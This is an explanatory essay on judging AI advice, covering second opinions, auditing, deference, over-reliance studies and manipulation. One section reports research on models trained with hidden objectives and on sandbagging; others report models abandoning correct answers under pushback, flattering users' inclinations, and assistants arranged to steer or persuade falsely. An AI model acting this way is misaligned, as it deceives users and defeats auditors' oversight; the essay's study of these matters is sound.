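In an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, which the study cites, models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked only "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Since expressing doubt alone can make the answers worse, it is safer to give the model a new fact or a specific objection and check whether the reply addresses it. The landlord could also ask about the clause in two fresh conversations, once as a landlord who hopes it is valid and once as a tenant who hopes it isn't. If the answer changes with the asker's hopes, he should give both answers less weight.

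A dishonest advisor can easily fake firmness, too. In the first chess game, one of the liars kept recommending a bad king move after everyone else had rejected it, reasoning that an honest advisor would not back down in front of people who might be lying.

### When a second opinion counts

A second advisor who agrees with the first seems to make the advice more credible. Goldman shows that this depends on why they agree. Suppose X believes a claim, and Y then says the same. Y's agreement is evidence for the claim only if

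P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false).

When advisor Y agrees with advisor X, the odds that X is right are multiplied by the probability that Y would agree if X were right, divided by the probability that Y would agree if X were wrong. If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. They also don't change if Y follows X 80% of the time both when X is right and when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Agreement from a thousand of them adds no evidence that X is right, even if each is as reliable as X.

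Y can satisfy the condition in two ways. She can reach her view without relying on X, for example by witnessing the event herself or running a separate experiment. Or she can listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X overlooked, and agree because none of them succeeds. Both ways work because Y might have caught the mistake if X had made one.

Suppose the landlord's model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about leases correctly. He could put his question to three separately developed models that are each as accurate. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be right on 72.9% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and all three wrong on 0.1%, so their unanimous answers are almost always correct. Three copies of his own model would share all its errors, so their unanimous answers would be correct only 90% of the time.

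Real models will share some of their errors. Suppose that on one question in twenty, all three repeat the same mistake from the text they all learned from, and that their other errors are unrelated. Each model is still right 90% of the time, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that their answer is correct.

| Who gives the same answer | All right | All wrong | Chance that the shared answer is right |
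|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Three copies with the same errors | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Three separate models that share a mistake on one question in twenty | 80.8% | 5.0% | 94.2% |
| One model and a letting agent who is right 80% of the time and makes unrelated errors | 72% | 2% | 97.3% |
| Three separate models with unrelated errors | 72.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With the shared mistake, two models that agree already give about 94%, and the third adds nothing. The letting agent is a worse advisor than any of the models, yet her agreement is worth more than that of two further models, because she learned the business from tenancies and disputes and doesn't share their mistake. If the landlord can get only one second opinion, he should look for someone who learned from different sources, even if that person is somewhat less accurate.

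Asking several models is more useful when they disagree. In the example with the shared mistake, the three models don't all agree on about 14% of questions, and the landlord could take just those to a solicitor. Asking one model the same question repeatedly can also help, because in practice it doesn't always give the same answer. Contradictions show him that the answer is unstable, though agreement is mostly evidence of what the model would say if he asked again.

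The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent until they have a reason to think otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in one field have usually learned from the same third parties. His objection applies more strongly to AI models, some of which were trained on other models' output. The same problem limits debates between two copies of one model. They can expose each other's weak arguments, but neither will point out a mistake that both make.

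The landlord can easily lose whatever independence the two models have if he pastes the first model's answer into the second and asks whether it is right. The second model may just agree, as models did with so many users who pushed back. He should put the original question to each model separately, then compare the answers.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats degrees and licences as a form of agreement, because the established experts who award them judge that the candidate has mastered the facts and methods they accept. An exam can show this mastery in people because someone who answers fifty unfamiliar questions about property law can usually answer others. The inference is weaker for a model, because its training data may have included the exam questions or similar ones, and because a model can do well on an exam but fail at related tasks that any person who passed could do.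 A score on unpublished questions from the landlord's own field is better evidence than a score on a famous exam.

Appraisals of an advisor also need checking. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies claiming that AI systems had outperformed clinicians, which found that only a tiny fraction had a design that could support the claim. Human credentials can mislead in the same way. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's argument that the expertise of mental health professionals is very doubtful despite their many qualifications.

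Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* describes a doctor who is too modest to believe her own diagnoses but may still be highly reliable in giving them. On that view of expertise, an appraisal of an AI advisor should measure how often its answers are right, and doesn't have to settle whether the model understands or believes anything. This works for advice on drug interactions and perhaps on leases. But Lackey also discusses Sarah McGrath's point that there is no independent and uncontroversial check on who the moral experts are. People who disagree about moral questions tend to disagree about whose moral judgement to trust, so a test of a model's moral advice mainly compares it with the views of whoever wrote the test.

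An advisor's interests are often easier to discover than its competence. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors did. This doesn't prove that anyone distorted the results, since companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study. But company-sponsored studies are so rarely unfavourable that a reader who knows only the sponsor and the conclusion learns little from one that isn't.

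Several parties may have an interest in what an AI advisor recommends. One company trains the model. Another may put it on a website and add instructions that users never see. Others may pay for advertising or pay commissions. The landlord should find out what each of them gains if he follows the advice, and be more careful where the answer is worth money to one of them. A letting agency with a free assistant on its website has an obvious reason to make it recommend the agency's services, and much less reason to make it mislead him about a tenant's notice period.

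Goldman notes that a bias is harder for a layperson to detect when an entire field shares it. If every popular shopping assistant took commissions from the same large retailers, comparing them would make their advice look more trustworthy than it was. The landlord would then need an advisor with a different source of income, such as a tenants' charity or a solicitor he pays by the hour.

### What auditors can find

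A model may also acquire an aim in training that its owner didn't intend, and a list of owners and advertisers would not reveal it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover such an aim. They deliberately trained a model to give the kinds of answers it had learned would score well in the automatic scoring used in training, whether or not these served the user. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and analysing the model's internal computations. The fourth team could only put questions to the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it.

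One model and four teams are too few to give a success rate, and an aim that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. *AuditBench (2026)* extends this work by testing auditing techniques on multiple models with hidden behaviours. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging (2025)* studies a different kind of concealment, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This would matter to someone choosing an advisor because most appraisals rely on the model doing its best.

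The calculation for clean checks also works for a clean audit. Suppose the landlord initially puts the chance of a hidden aim at 1%. If auditors with full access would find such an aim three times in four and never raise a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance to about 0.25%. If they could only question the model and would find the aim one time in ten, a clean report lowers it only to about 0.9%. In either case, the auditors might report that they found no evidence of a hidden aim.

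Before relying on an audit, the landlord should therefore find out who paid the auditors and whether they could examine the training data and the model's internal workings. He should also make sure they examined the version he is using. It helps to know whether they have found aims that somebody else had planted in a model, since that is the closest thing auditors have to a track record.

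## How much weight to give the advice

The landlord may choose his advisor well and still disagree with it about a particular clause. His own opinion is then probably the worse of the two, and philosophers disagree about whether his reasons for it should still count. On the preemption view, an authority's answer should replace his own reasons. On the total evidence view, he should treat the answer as strong evidence and weigh it together with them.

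### The case for replacing your own judgement

Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for legal and political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Benjamin Lange gives the main argument for it in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. The argument is that if an authority reliably gets more answers right than you do, you should adopt its answers, because any compromise between its answers and yours gives weight to the less reliable source.

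Suppose an insurance claims handler has to decide whether a policy covers each claim. In this invented example, an AI system gets 95% of these yes-or-no questions right, she gets 70% right, and their errors are unrelated. If she always follows the system, 950 of every 1,000 decisions will be correct. They will disagree about 320 claims. If she follows her own judgment in one in five of those disagreements, choosing which ones by mood, she will get only 900 decisions right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she will get 825 right.

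The system's answer probably already reflects most of what she knows about insurance, though she may feel that it is irresponsible to set that knowledge aside. If the file shows that a pipe had been leaking for months, and the system has read the file, she would count the leak twice by adjusting the answer for it.

### Objections and a compromise

Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. One objection is that an authority can miss something a layperson knows. The policyholder may have phoned the handler last week to extend her cover, and the call may be missing from the file. Because the system is nearly always right, she may assume it has allowed for the call, and so leave out the one fact she could have added.

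People who have given up their own reasons also have trouble noticing that they trust the wrong authority. Lackey raised this objection about human communities whose members learn to trust leaders who don't deserve it. Members can sometimes catch a leader hesitating or contradicting himself, but an AI system's wrong answers may show no such signs. The system may also select what its users read.

A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an AI system's unexplained diagnosis has no grounds for believing it except that the system produced it. If she later learns that the system is faulty, she has no reason left to believe the diagnosis.

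Lange therefore proposes that users add the output of a proven system to their own reasons. They should defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which somebody has validated the system.
- There are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

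He adds that few current systems will easily qualify for this kind of deference, partly because users need a way to notice when one of the four situations arises.

A preemptionist could accept most of the list. If a system is biased or working outside its field, it isn't an authority on the question, so its answer was never supposed to replace anyone's own reasons. Constantin and Grundmann, whom Lange cites, defend a version of preemption that makes this reply easier, on which the handler's reasons lose their force because she has learned that she judges them less reliably than the authority does. She can still consider the phone call, since the system hasn't judged it. She can add the call to the file and ask again, as Lange also suggests. She should do this in a new conversation with the complete file, because models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user merely objects to it.

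The two views then lead to nearly the same decisions. Outside its exceptions, Lange's rule is that the user should defer. The remaining dispute is whether the handler's own opinion has any use once she has decided not to act on it.

### Your own judgement as an alarm

In 1,000 claims, the answers will combine as follows.

| | Handler right | Handler wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 665 | 285 |
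| System wrong | 35 | 15 |

When they disagree, the system is right about 285 of 320 claims, or 89%, so she should follow it. But it is wrong about the other 11%, compared with only 2% of the claims on which they agree (15 of 680). A strict preemptionist who had set her own opinion aside would be 95% confident in both cases. She would make the same decisions without knowing which were risky.

Suppose a senior colleague can settle any claim for certain. If the handler sends him only the 320 disputed claims, he will find 35 of the system's 50 errors. He would have to review 700 randomly picked claims to find as many.

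Whether this is worth doing depends on what reviews and errors cost. If a review costs £50 and an undetected error costs £1,000, reviewing nothing costs £50,000 in errors, and reviewing everything costs £50,000 in reviews. Reviewing only the disputed claims costs £31,000, made up of £16,000 in reviews and £15,000 for the 15 remaining errors. Her opinions therefore save £19,000, or £19 a claim, although she never overrules the system herself. Forming an opinion on each claim is worthwhile as long as it takes less than £19 of her time.

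The saving depends on how good her judgement is.

| Handler's own accuracy | Disputed claims per 1,000 | System's errors among them (of 50) | Chance that the system is wrong in a dispute | Saving per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 140 | 45 | 32% | £38.00 |
| 80% | 230 | 40 | 17% | £28.50 |
| 70% | 320 | 35 | 11% | £19.00 |
| 60% | 410 | 30 | 7% | £9.50 |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% | £0.00 |

As her accuracy falls, she disputes more claims and catches fewer errors. At 50%, she chooses claims for review no better than a coin toss would. If a handler stopped practising, her accuracy could fall from one row of this table to the next over months without her noticing.

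The figures also hold only if her errors are unrelated to the system's. If half of its errors come from an outdated manual that she uses too, she will miss all of those and catch only about 35% of the total. She also has to form her opinion before she sees the system's answer, or she may find that answer reasonable and stop thinking.

Sometimes she should overrule the system. If she is right about 99% of flood claims and the system about 95%, she will be right in 84% of their disagreements about floods. But she needs a record of her own checked answers to know this, because feeling sure is a poor guide to being right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. In one of their experiments, the students rated their confidence at 64 out of 100 on average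 but got 49% right, about the same as guessing. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions, but people also tend to consult an advisor about difficult questions.

### What people do when the advice is wrong

An alarm helps only people who form an opinion and pay attention to it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether people still do this when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and some participants could also consult an AI model. The model's answers were almost always wrong because the researchers had picked details that online texts rarely mention.

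In the first experiment, participants without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. When accuracy earned no money, people with access to the model answered about 9% of the questions correctly, compared with about 28% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake. When the model's answer appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when no answer appeared.

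The participants had no way of knowing how bad the advice was, so its poor quality doesn't rule out sensible delegation, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it does. The researchers found that some newer models often answered most of these questions correctly, and someone who expects an AI model to be right three times in four has good reason to give its answer with a confidence of about 75.

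The loss of correct answers is harder to defend. When the model was available, participants gave only about a third of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. Many must have known the right answer, or been able to reach it, and given the model's answer instead. They were treating the model as preemptionists treat an authority, although it had no track record with them.

Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the version that reminded them of these stakes before every question, people with access to the model declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also consulted the model less often. At these rates, they would still have lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while people without the model, who declined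 41% of the questions, would have lost about half a cent.

These experiments can't show what people do with an advisor that is often right, because the advice was almost always wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an advisor that was right about half the time. Their 1,372 participants solved puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Hidden instructions made an AI assistant randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, participants followed 73% of the wrong ones.

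These percentages exaggerate the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without the assistant. Accuracy is a better measure. In the first experiment, participants without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. That averages to about 51%, so even an assistant that was wrong half the time helped slightly.

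If people had behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles, whereas copying every answer would have solved 95%. People can therefore ask an advisor too rarely, even if they follow its advice too readily when they do ask.

Participants who consulted the assistant rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its correct ones. The claims handler, who forms her opinion first, disagrees with 70% of the system's wrong answers and 30% of its correct ones. A participant's rejection was about as good a sign of an error as the handler's disagreement, but participants accepted four in five wrong answers. Access to the assistant also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the assistant's answers were wrong.

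### What makes people more careful

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed more of its correct answers, 92% compared with 88%. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show how much each contributed.

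Jones and colleagues varied feedback alone. Their students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, even if it was false. In one experiment, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. Half the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 out of 100. The assistant argued for the wrong answer to this question. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

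| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record had no clear effect, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, students relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong. But two thirds of those who had seen it answer four questions correctly then followed its wrong advice on a fifth question, even though they knew the answer. An advisor that is honest until an important question comes up and then misleads, as in Sobel's model, would often succeed with such users.

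Even without feedback, the students had some idea which assistant was worse. In an earlier experiment of the series, they rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right. Yet on a final question they were unsure about, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 89% of them and the always-right one 90%.

The students' prior knowledge gave them some protection. In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the assistant persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they were least sure about, it persuaded them of falsehoods as readily as of truths. This fits the bottom row of the handler's table, where someone who can only guess gets no warning from her own opinion.

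The experiments were a severe test, because few ordinary assistants are instructed to persuade at any cost. They also show that a general warning achieves little, since the students had been told that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with false AI answers and finds that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one study, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Explanations could make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. Citing sources seemed to help, probably because it makes checking easier. Describing where a particular system tends to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. The handler would therefore learn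 more from a note that the system often misreads subsidence exclusions than from a reminder that it may be wrong.

The review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which many studies conflate. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so when a warning fails, they often can't show whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. These failures need different remedies. Someone who doubts an answer but doesn't check it may need an easier way to check, and another warning won't help.

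People may also be slow to give an AI system credit for catching mistakes. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 participants plan a course schedule with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid course, and an AI assistant caught the mistake before the schedule was final. Participants trusted the advisor less after the mistake, but they didn't trust the AI assistant more for correcting it. That was reasonable, because a single correction is weak evidence. Over many cases, though, they could use a record of who corrected whom to judge whose advice deserves more weight.

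The handler can build such a record as part of her work. She would write down her own answer, including "I don't know", before reading the system's, and her colleague would tell her how each disputed claim turned out. She should also send him a few claims on which she and the system agree, because otherwise she won't discover the errors she shares with it.

### Moral and personal questions

The track-record argument for preemption assumes that someone can establish how often the advisor is right. That is usually possible for insurance claims but rarely for moral questions because, as McGrath pointed out, there is no uncontroversial way to check who the moral experts are. An AI system may give its users better moral advice than they would give themselves, but they would struggle to find that out.

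Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. How likely he is to fall if he stays at home is a factual question, and she may be right to defer almost completely to a system with a good record on such predictions. But she also has to decide how much his wish to stay should count against his safety and her own career. It is unclear what being right 95% of the time would mean for that decision, so she can't work out how much weight to give the advice the way the claims handler can.

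The right answer for the daughter also depends partly on her own values. The claims handler and the system are interpreting the same policy, so the handler's opinion can be worse than the system's in every respect. But the daughter knows things about her relationship with her father that no advisor does, and some of what matters may become clear to her only as she thinks about it. She also owes him an explanation, and telling him that the system recommended it would not count as one, even if the recommendation was good.

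None of this rules out moral deference. If she and her brother are dividing their father's furniture, and she knows she tends to favour herself, she may do best to accept a stranger's division without argument. But the stranger only needs to have no stake in the outcome, not moral expertise.

An advisor can also point out a consideration she had overlooked, and she can then judge its importance herself. This is closer to the total evidence view, except that her conclusion depends mainly on the reason and little on the advisor's endorsement. She still has to look for reasons on the other side, because the advisor may have mentioned only those that support its recommendation.

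Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether AI advice changes what people do when there is no objectively correct answer. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Before the discussion, those with an advisor stated how much they were inclined to give.

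Participants rated the AI advisor as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. Yet they donated £25.80 on average after talking to it, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that AI advice has no effect. Based on the published figures, the true effect of talking to the AI, compared with getting no advice, could be anything from a drop of about £10, or a third of the donation, to an increase of £1.

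The conversations may explain why the effect was no larger. The AI advisor affirmed what the user was inclined to do in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37, nearly the same as the human advisors' suggestions. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the people it was talking to.

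This makes agreement a poor guide to whether a moral decision is sound. If the daughter says she is leaning towards the care home and the model supports her, it may be doing little more than repeating her own opinion. She would learn more by describing the situation without saying which way she leans.

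## How to tell good advice from manipulation

Suppose the daughter describes her father's situation to a free assistant on the website of a company that runs care homes, without saying which way she leans. The assistant tells her that after a fall at home her father could lie on the floor for hours, and that the company's nearest home has a nurse on duty all night. Both statements are true, and she books a visit. If the company arranged the answer to get bookings, it has steered her. It is harder to say whether the company has also manipulated her, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

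### Three accounts of manipulation

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that manipulation differs from both because it is hidden. In one of its examples, a person who loves martinis worries about gaining weight. Friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where this person will see them, and the plan works. The articles are accurate and not drinking is the better decision, but anyone who learned they had been influenced this way would feel manipulated.

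Nobody can know about every influence on a decision. Susser and colleagues therefore count an influence as hidden if it violates an assumption people can usually rely on. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a packet assume health officials want them to stop smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, the same warning would be manipulative.

This account has trouble explaining manipulation that the target notices. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, though she may see exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that people in her position either cannot resist, which makes it coercion, or could have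 resisted but acted on bad reasons. But it seems odd to say that Janice's father coerced her, and saying that she acted on bad reasons leaves out his part in giving her those reasons.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it. This objection is less of a problem, because Susser and colleagues use a separate term, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation.

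Klenk himself thinks that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to. (Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces "careless" with "indifferent", because manipulators often plan carefully.) Janice's father fits this description. So do the advertisers in another of Klenk's examples, who show baby products to a marketing expert as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

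By the account in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a lot of ordinary behaviour is manipulative. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children and that many sellers manipulate their customers, but he says manipulation in his sense need not be wrong. Someone who learns that advice is manipulative in this sense therefore still knows very little about whether to follow it. Klenk even counts as manipulative a politician who wins an election with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it. Her voters heard sound reasons, and a sincere candidate could have given the same speech.

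Robert Noggle, whose account is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), holds that manipulators try to give people faulty mental states, such as false beliefs, unwarranted emotions, or too much attention to things that matter little. Iago does this to Othello, and so does an advisor who makes people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on his. The care-home assistant might also be manipulative, if the company meant the assistant's true statement about falls to make the daughter worry about them more than she should.

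Peer pressure is harder to explain this way, because a teenager who starts smoking to keep his friends may have no false beliefs. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle tried to explain both kinds of case with one theory. He now thinks that pressure also works by causing a mistake, in which people give in against their own better judgement. That may describe some teenagers, but others may deliberately decide that their friends matter more than their health.

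It is also unclear whose standard decides what is faulty. Noggle's original account used the influencer's own view. In Barnhill's example, Janice's father believes she ought to feel guilty, so by that standard he isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, by which he may well be manipulating her.

### Systems without intentions

If manipulation depends on what the influencer believes or wants, it is doubtful whether software can manipulate anyone. Susser and colleagues think that manipulation has to be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content, layouts and notifications, and keeps whatever makes users buy more or vote for a certain candidate. Such an algorithm could easily end up using methods that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

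Some philosophers would drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, and *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* excludes only accidental influence. Others say that a system without intentions manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence merely resembles manipulation. One could also blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent such influence.

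Klenk suspects that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them. He argues that most machines cannot understand what it is for one thing to be a reason for another, so they cannot choose a method of influence because it reveals reasons. He supports this with a book from 2018, but language models developed since then can at least list and compare reasons. His argument would also imply that a route planner manipulates drivers when it shows them a traffic jam, if we regard the planner as an agent.

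The daughter can leave this dispute open and ask why the system gives the answers it does. Suppose the company tested two openings, one about falls and one about the costs of different kinds of care, and kept the one about falls because it led to more bookings. Neither the software nor anyone at the company needs to have intended to frighten people. The company would have kept that opening even if it left families understanding their choices less well. Barnhill has similarly argued that, for many practical purposes, identifying what is troubling about a particular influence matters more than agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

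### How true statements can steer

There is some evidence that patients are more willing to have an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A surgeon has to put one of these figures first, so some people argue that choosing the order deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into people, and who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused because some bumping was unavoidable.

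The order of the figures would not affect a perfectly rational patient, but true information can steer even people who reason perfectly and know how it was selected. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow, demonstrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must report its result truthfully, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

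Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions by choosing a less informative investigation. Suppose every culprit leaves a trace of blood, and three in seven innocent defendants have the same blood type as the culprit. A DNA test would show exactly who is guilty, but the prosecutor orders only a blood-type test. (The blood test is an illustration, but the proportions are from Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution.) The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

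| | Blood type matches | Blood type doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

If a defendant's blood type matches, the probability of guilt is 30 out of 60, or one half, and the judge convicts. So she convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. No other investigation would give the prosecutor more convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts have to be guilty, and only 30 defendants are guilty. The result doesn't depend on the judge convicting at even odds, because a test that matched 29 innocent people instead of 30 would make guilt slightly more likely than innocence and still produce 59 convictions.

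The judge makes no mistake in her reasoning, but the evidence benefits only the prosecutor. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

The judge already knows how the prosecutor chose the test, so telling her wouldn't help. The theory assumes that people understand how information arises and respond to it rationally (Kamenica, 2019). A better test would help her. She could order the DNA test herself, if she has the power. Or she could announce in advance that she will convict only if guilt is at least 90% likely. Out of 100 cases, the prosecutor's best test would then lead to about 33 convictions, 30 of them of guilty people, and the judge would decide about 97 cases correctly. But she would have to keep her word even when the evidence made guilt 80% likely and she was tempted to convict.

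The three accounts disagree about whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. He hides nothing from her, and she believes exactly what the evidence supports, so he probably doesn't manipulate her on Susser and colleagues' account or on Noggle's. He probably does on Klenk's account, because he chose the test by how many convictions it would produce.

A care-home company could use a questionnaire in the same way. If it asks only whether a parent is over 80, lives alone and has fallen before, most parents who need residential care will get the result "may need residential care", but so will many who would do well at home with some help.

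### Why the wording is not enough

Suppose the assistant tells the daughter that a fall is the greatest danger her father faces at home. The assistant may be a system that would have named a different danger if the facts had been different, or one that chose this statement from twenty true ones because it helps fill care home beds. She can't tell which by reading the statement more closely.

An advisor's wording sometimes reveals manipulation, such as an invented deadline or an attempt to make the user feel guilty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, used manipulative cues in conversation. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how likely the model was to change what people believed or did. A text with few such cues may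 therefore still have a large effect on its reader. The study's measure of success also counted changes due to ordinary persuasion, so it can't show how much of the effect was manipulation.

To judge the advice, the daughter needs to know what the assistant would have said in other circumstances. Good advice would change if the facts about her father or her own aims were different, but not if only the advisor's interests were different. The prosecutor's evidence does depend on his interests, because he would order the DNA test if he earned a bonus for correct verdicts.

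An advisor whose advice depends on its interests can still be right. One of the company's homes may be the best place for her father. But the company would probably have recommended it even if it weren't, so she learns very little from the recommendation and has to judge the reasons for it herself.

### Four questions to ask about advice

The daughter can't observe what the assistant would have said, but these four questions can help her estimate it:

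- Would the advice survive my learning why the advisor chose it?
- Would it be the same if the advisor's interest were reversed?
- Which options did it leave out?
- Would I endorse this influence on reflection?

If the daughter learned that the company mentions falls first because this brings in bookings, she might go back and ask how likely a fall really is. She would then find the advice less convincing, which suggests that the company was steering her. But learning about a motive can also make people reject good advice. If smokers discovered that the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings, they would be right to be angry, but smoking would be no less dangerous. Bad influence can also continue after the motive is disclosed. The judge knows why the prosecutor chose the blood test and still convicts, and Janice may understand her father perfectly and still stay at home. Experiments are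 needed to show how often real people change their choices after a disclosure. The daughter should use what she learns about the motive to decide which reasons still hold and what evidence is missing.

She could picture the same assistant working for a company with the opposite interest, such as an agency that sends carers to people's homes, and ask what it would say. It might begin with how unhappy some people are after they leave their own house. If so, she should look into that before she decides. The same question would also reveal what is wrong with the prosecutor's evidence, which was persuasive even to people who knew his motive. But she has to know what the interest is, and she may never hear that the company also earns a commission from a firm that buys old people's houses. The question also won't reveal a bias that has nothing to do with anyone's interest. If a model favours care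 homes because the texts it learned from do, it will give the same bad advice whoever owns it. Her guess about what the other assistant would say may also be wrong, so someone who can change an assistant's instructions would do better to change them and compare the answers.

An advisor can also steer her by choosing which options to mention. The assistant might compare three of the company's homes accurately and never mention a live-in carer, a fall alarm or her brother's spare room. The political scientist William Riker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called tactics of this general kind "structuring the world so you can win". Omissions are hard to judge because every answer leaves out most of what it could have mentioned, usually for good reasons. She will also only notice that an option is missing if she has heard of it. If she asks the assistant what it left out, she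 is again relying on it to choose what to mention. She would do better to write down her options before she consults it, and to ask someone who gains nothing from her choice to add to them. Even with a complete list, the assistant can still steer her by describing some options more attractively than others.

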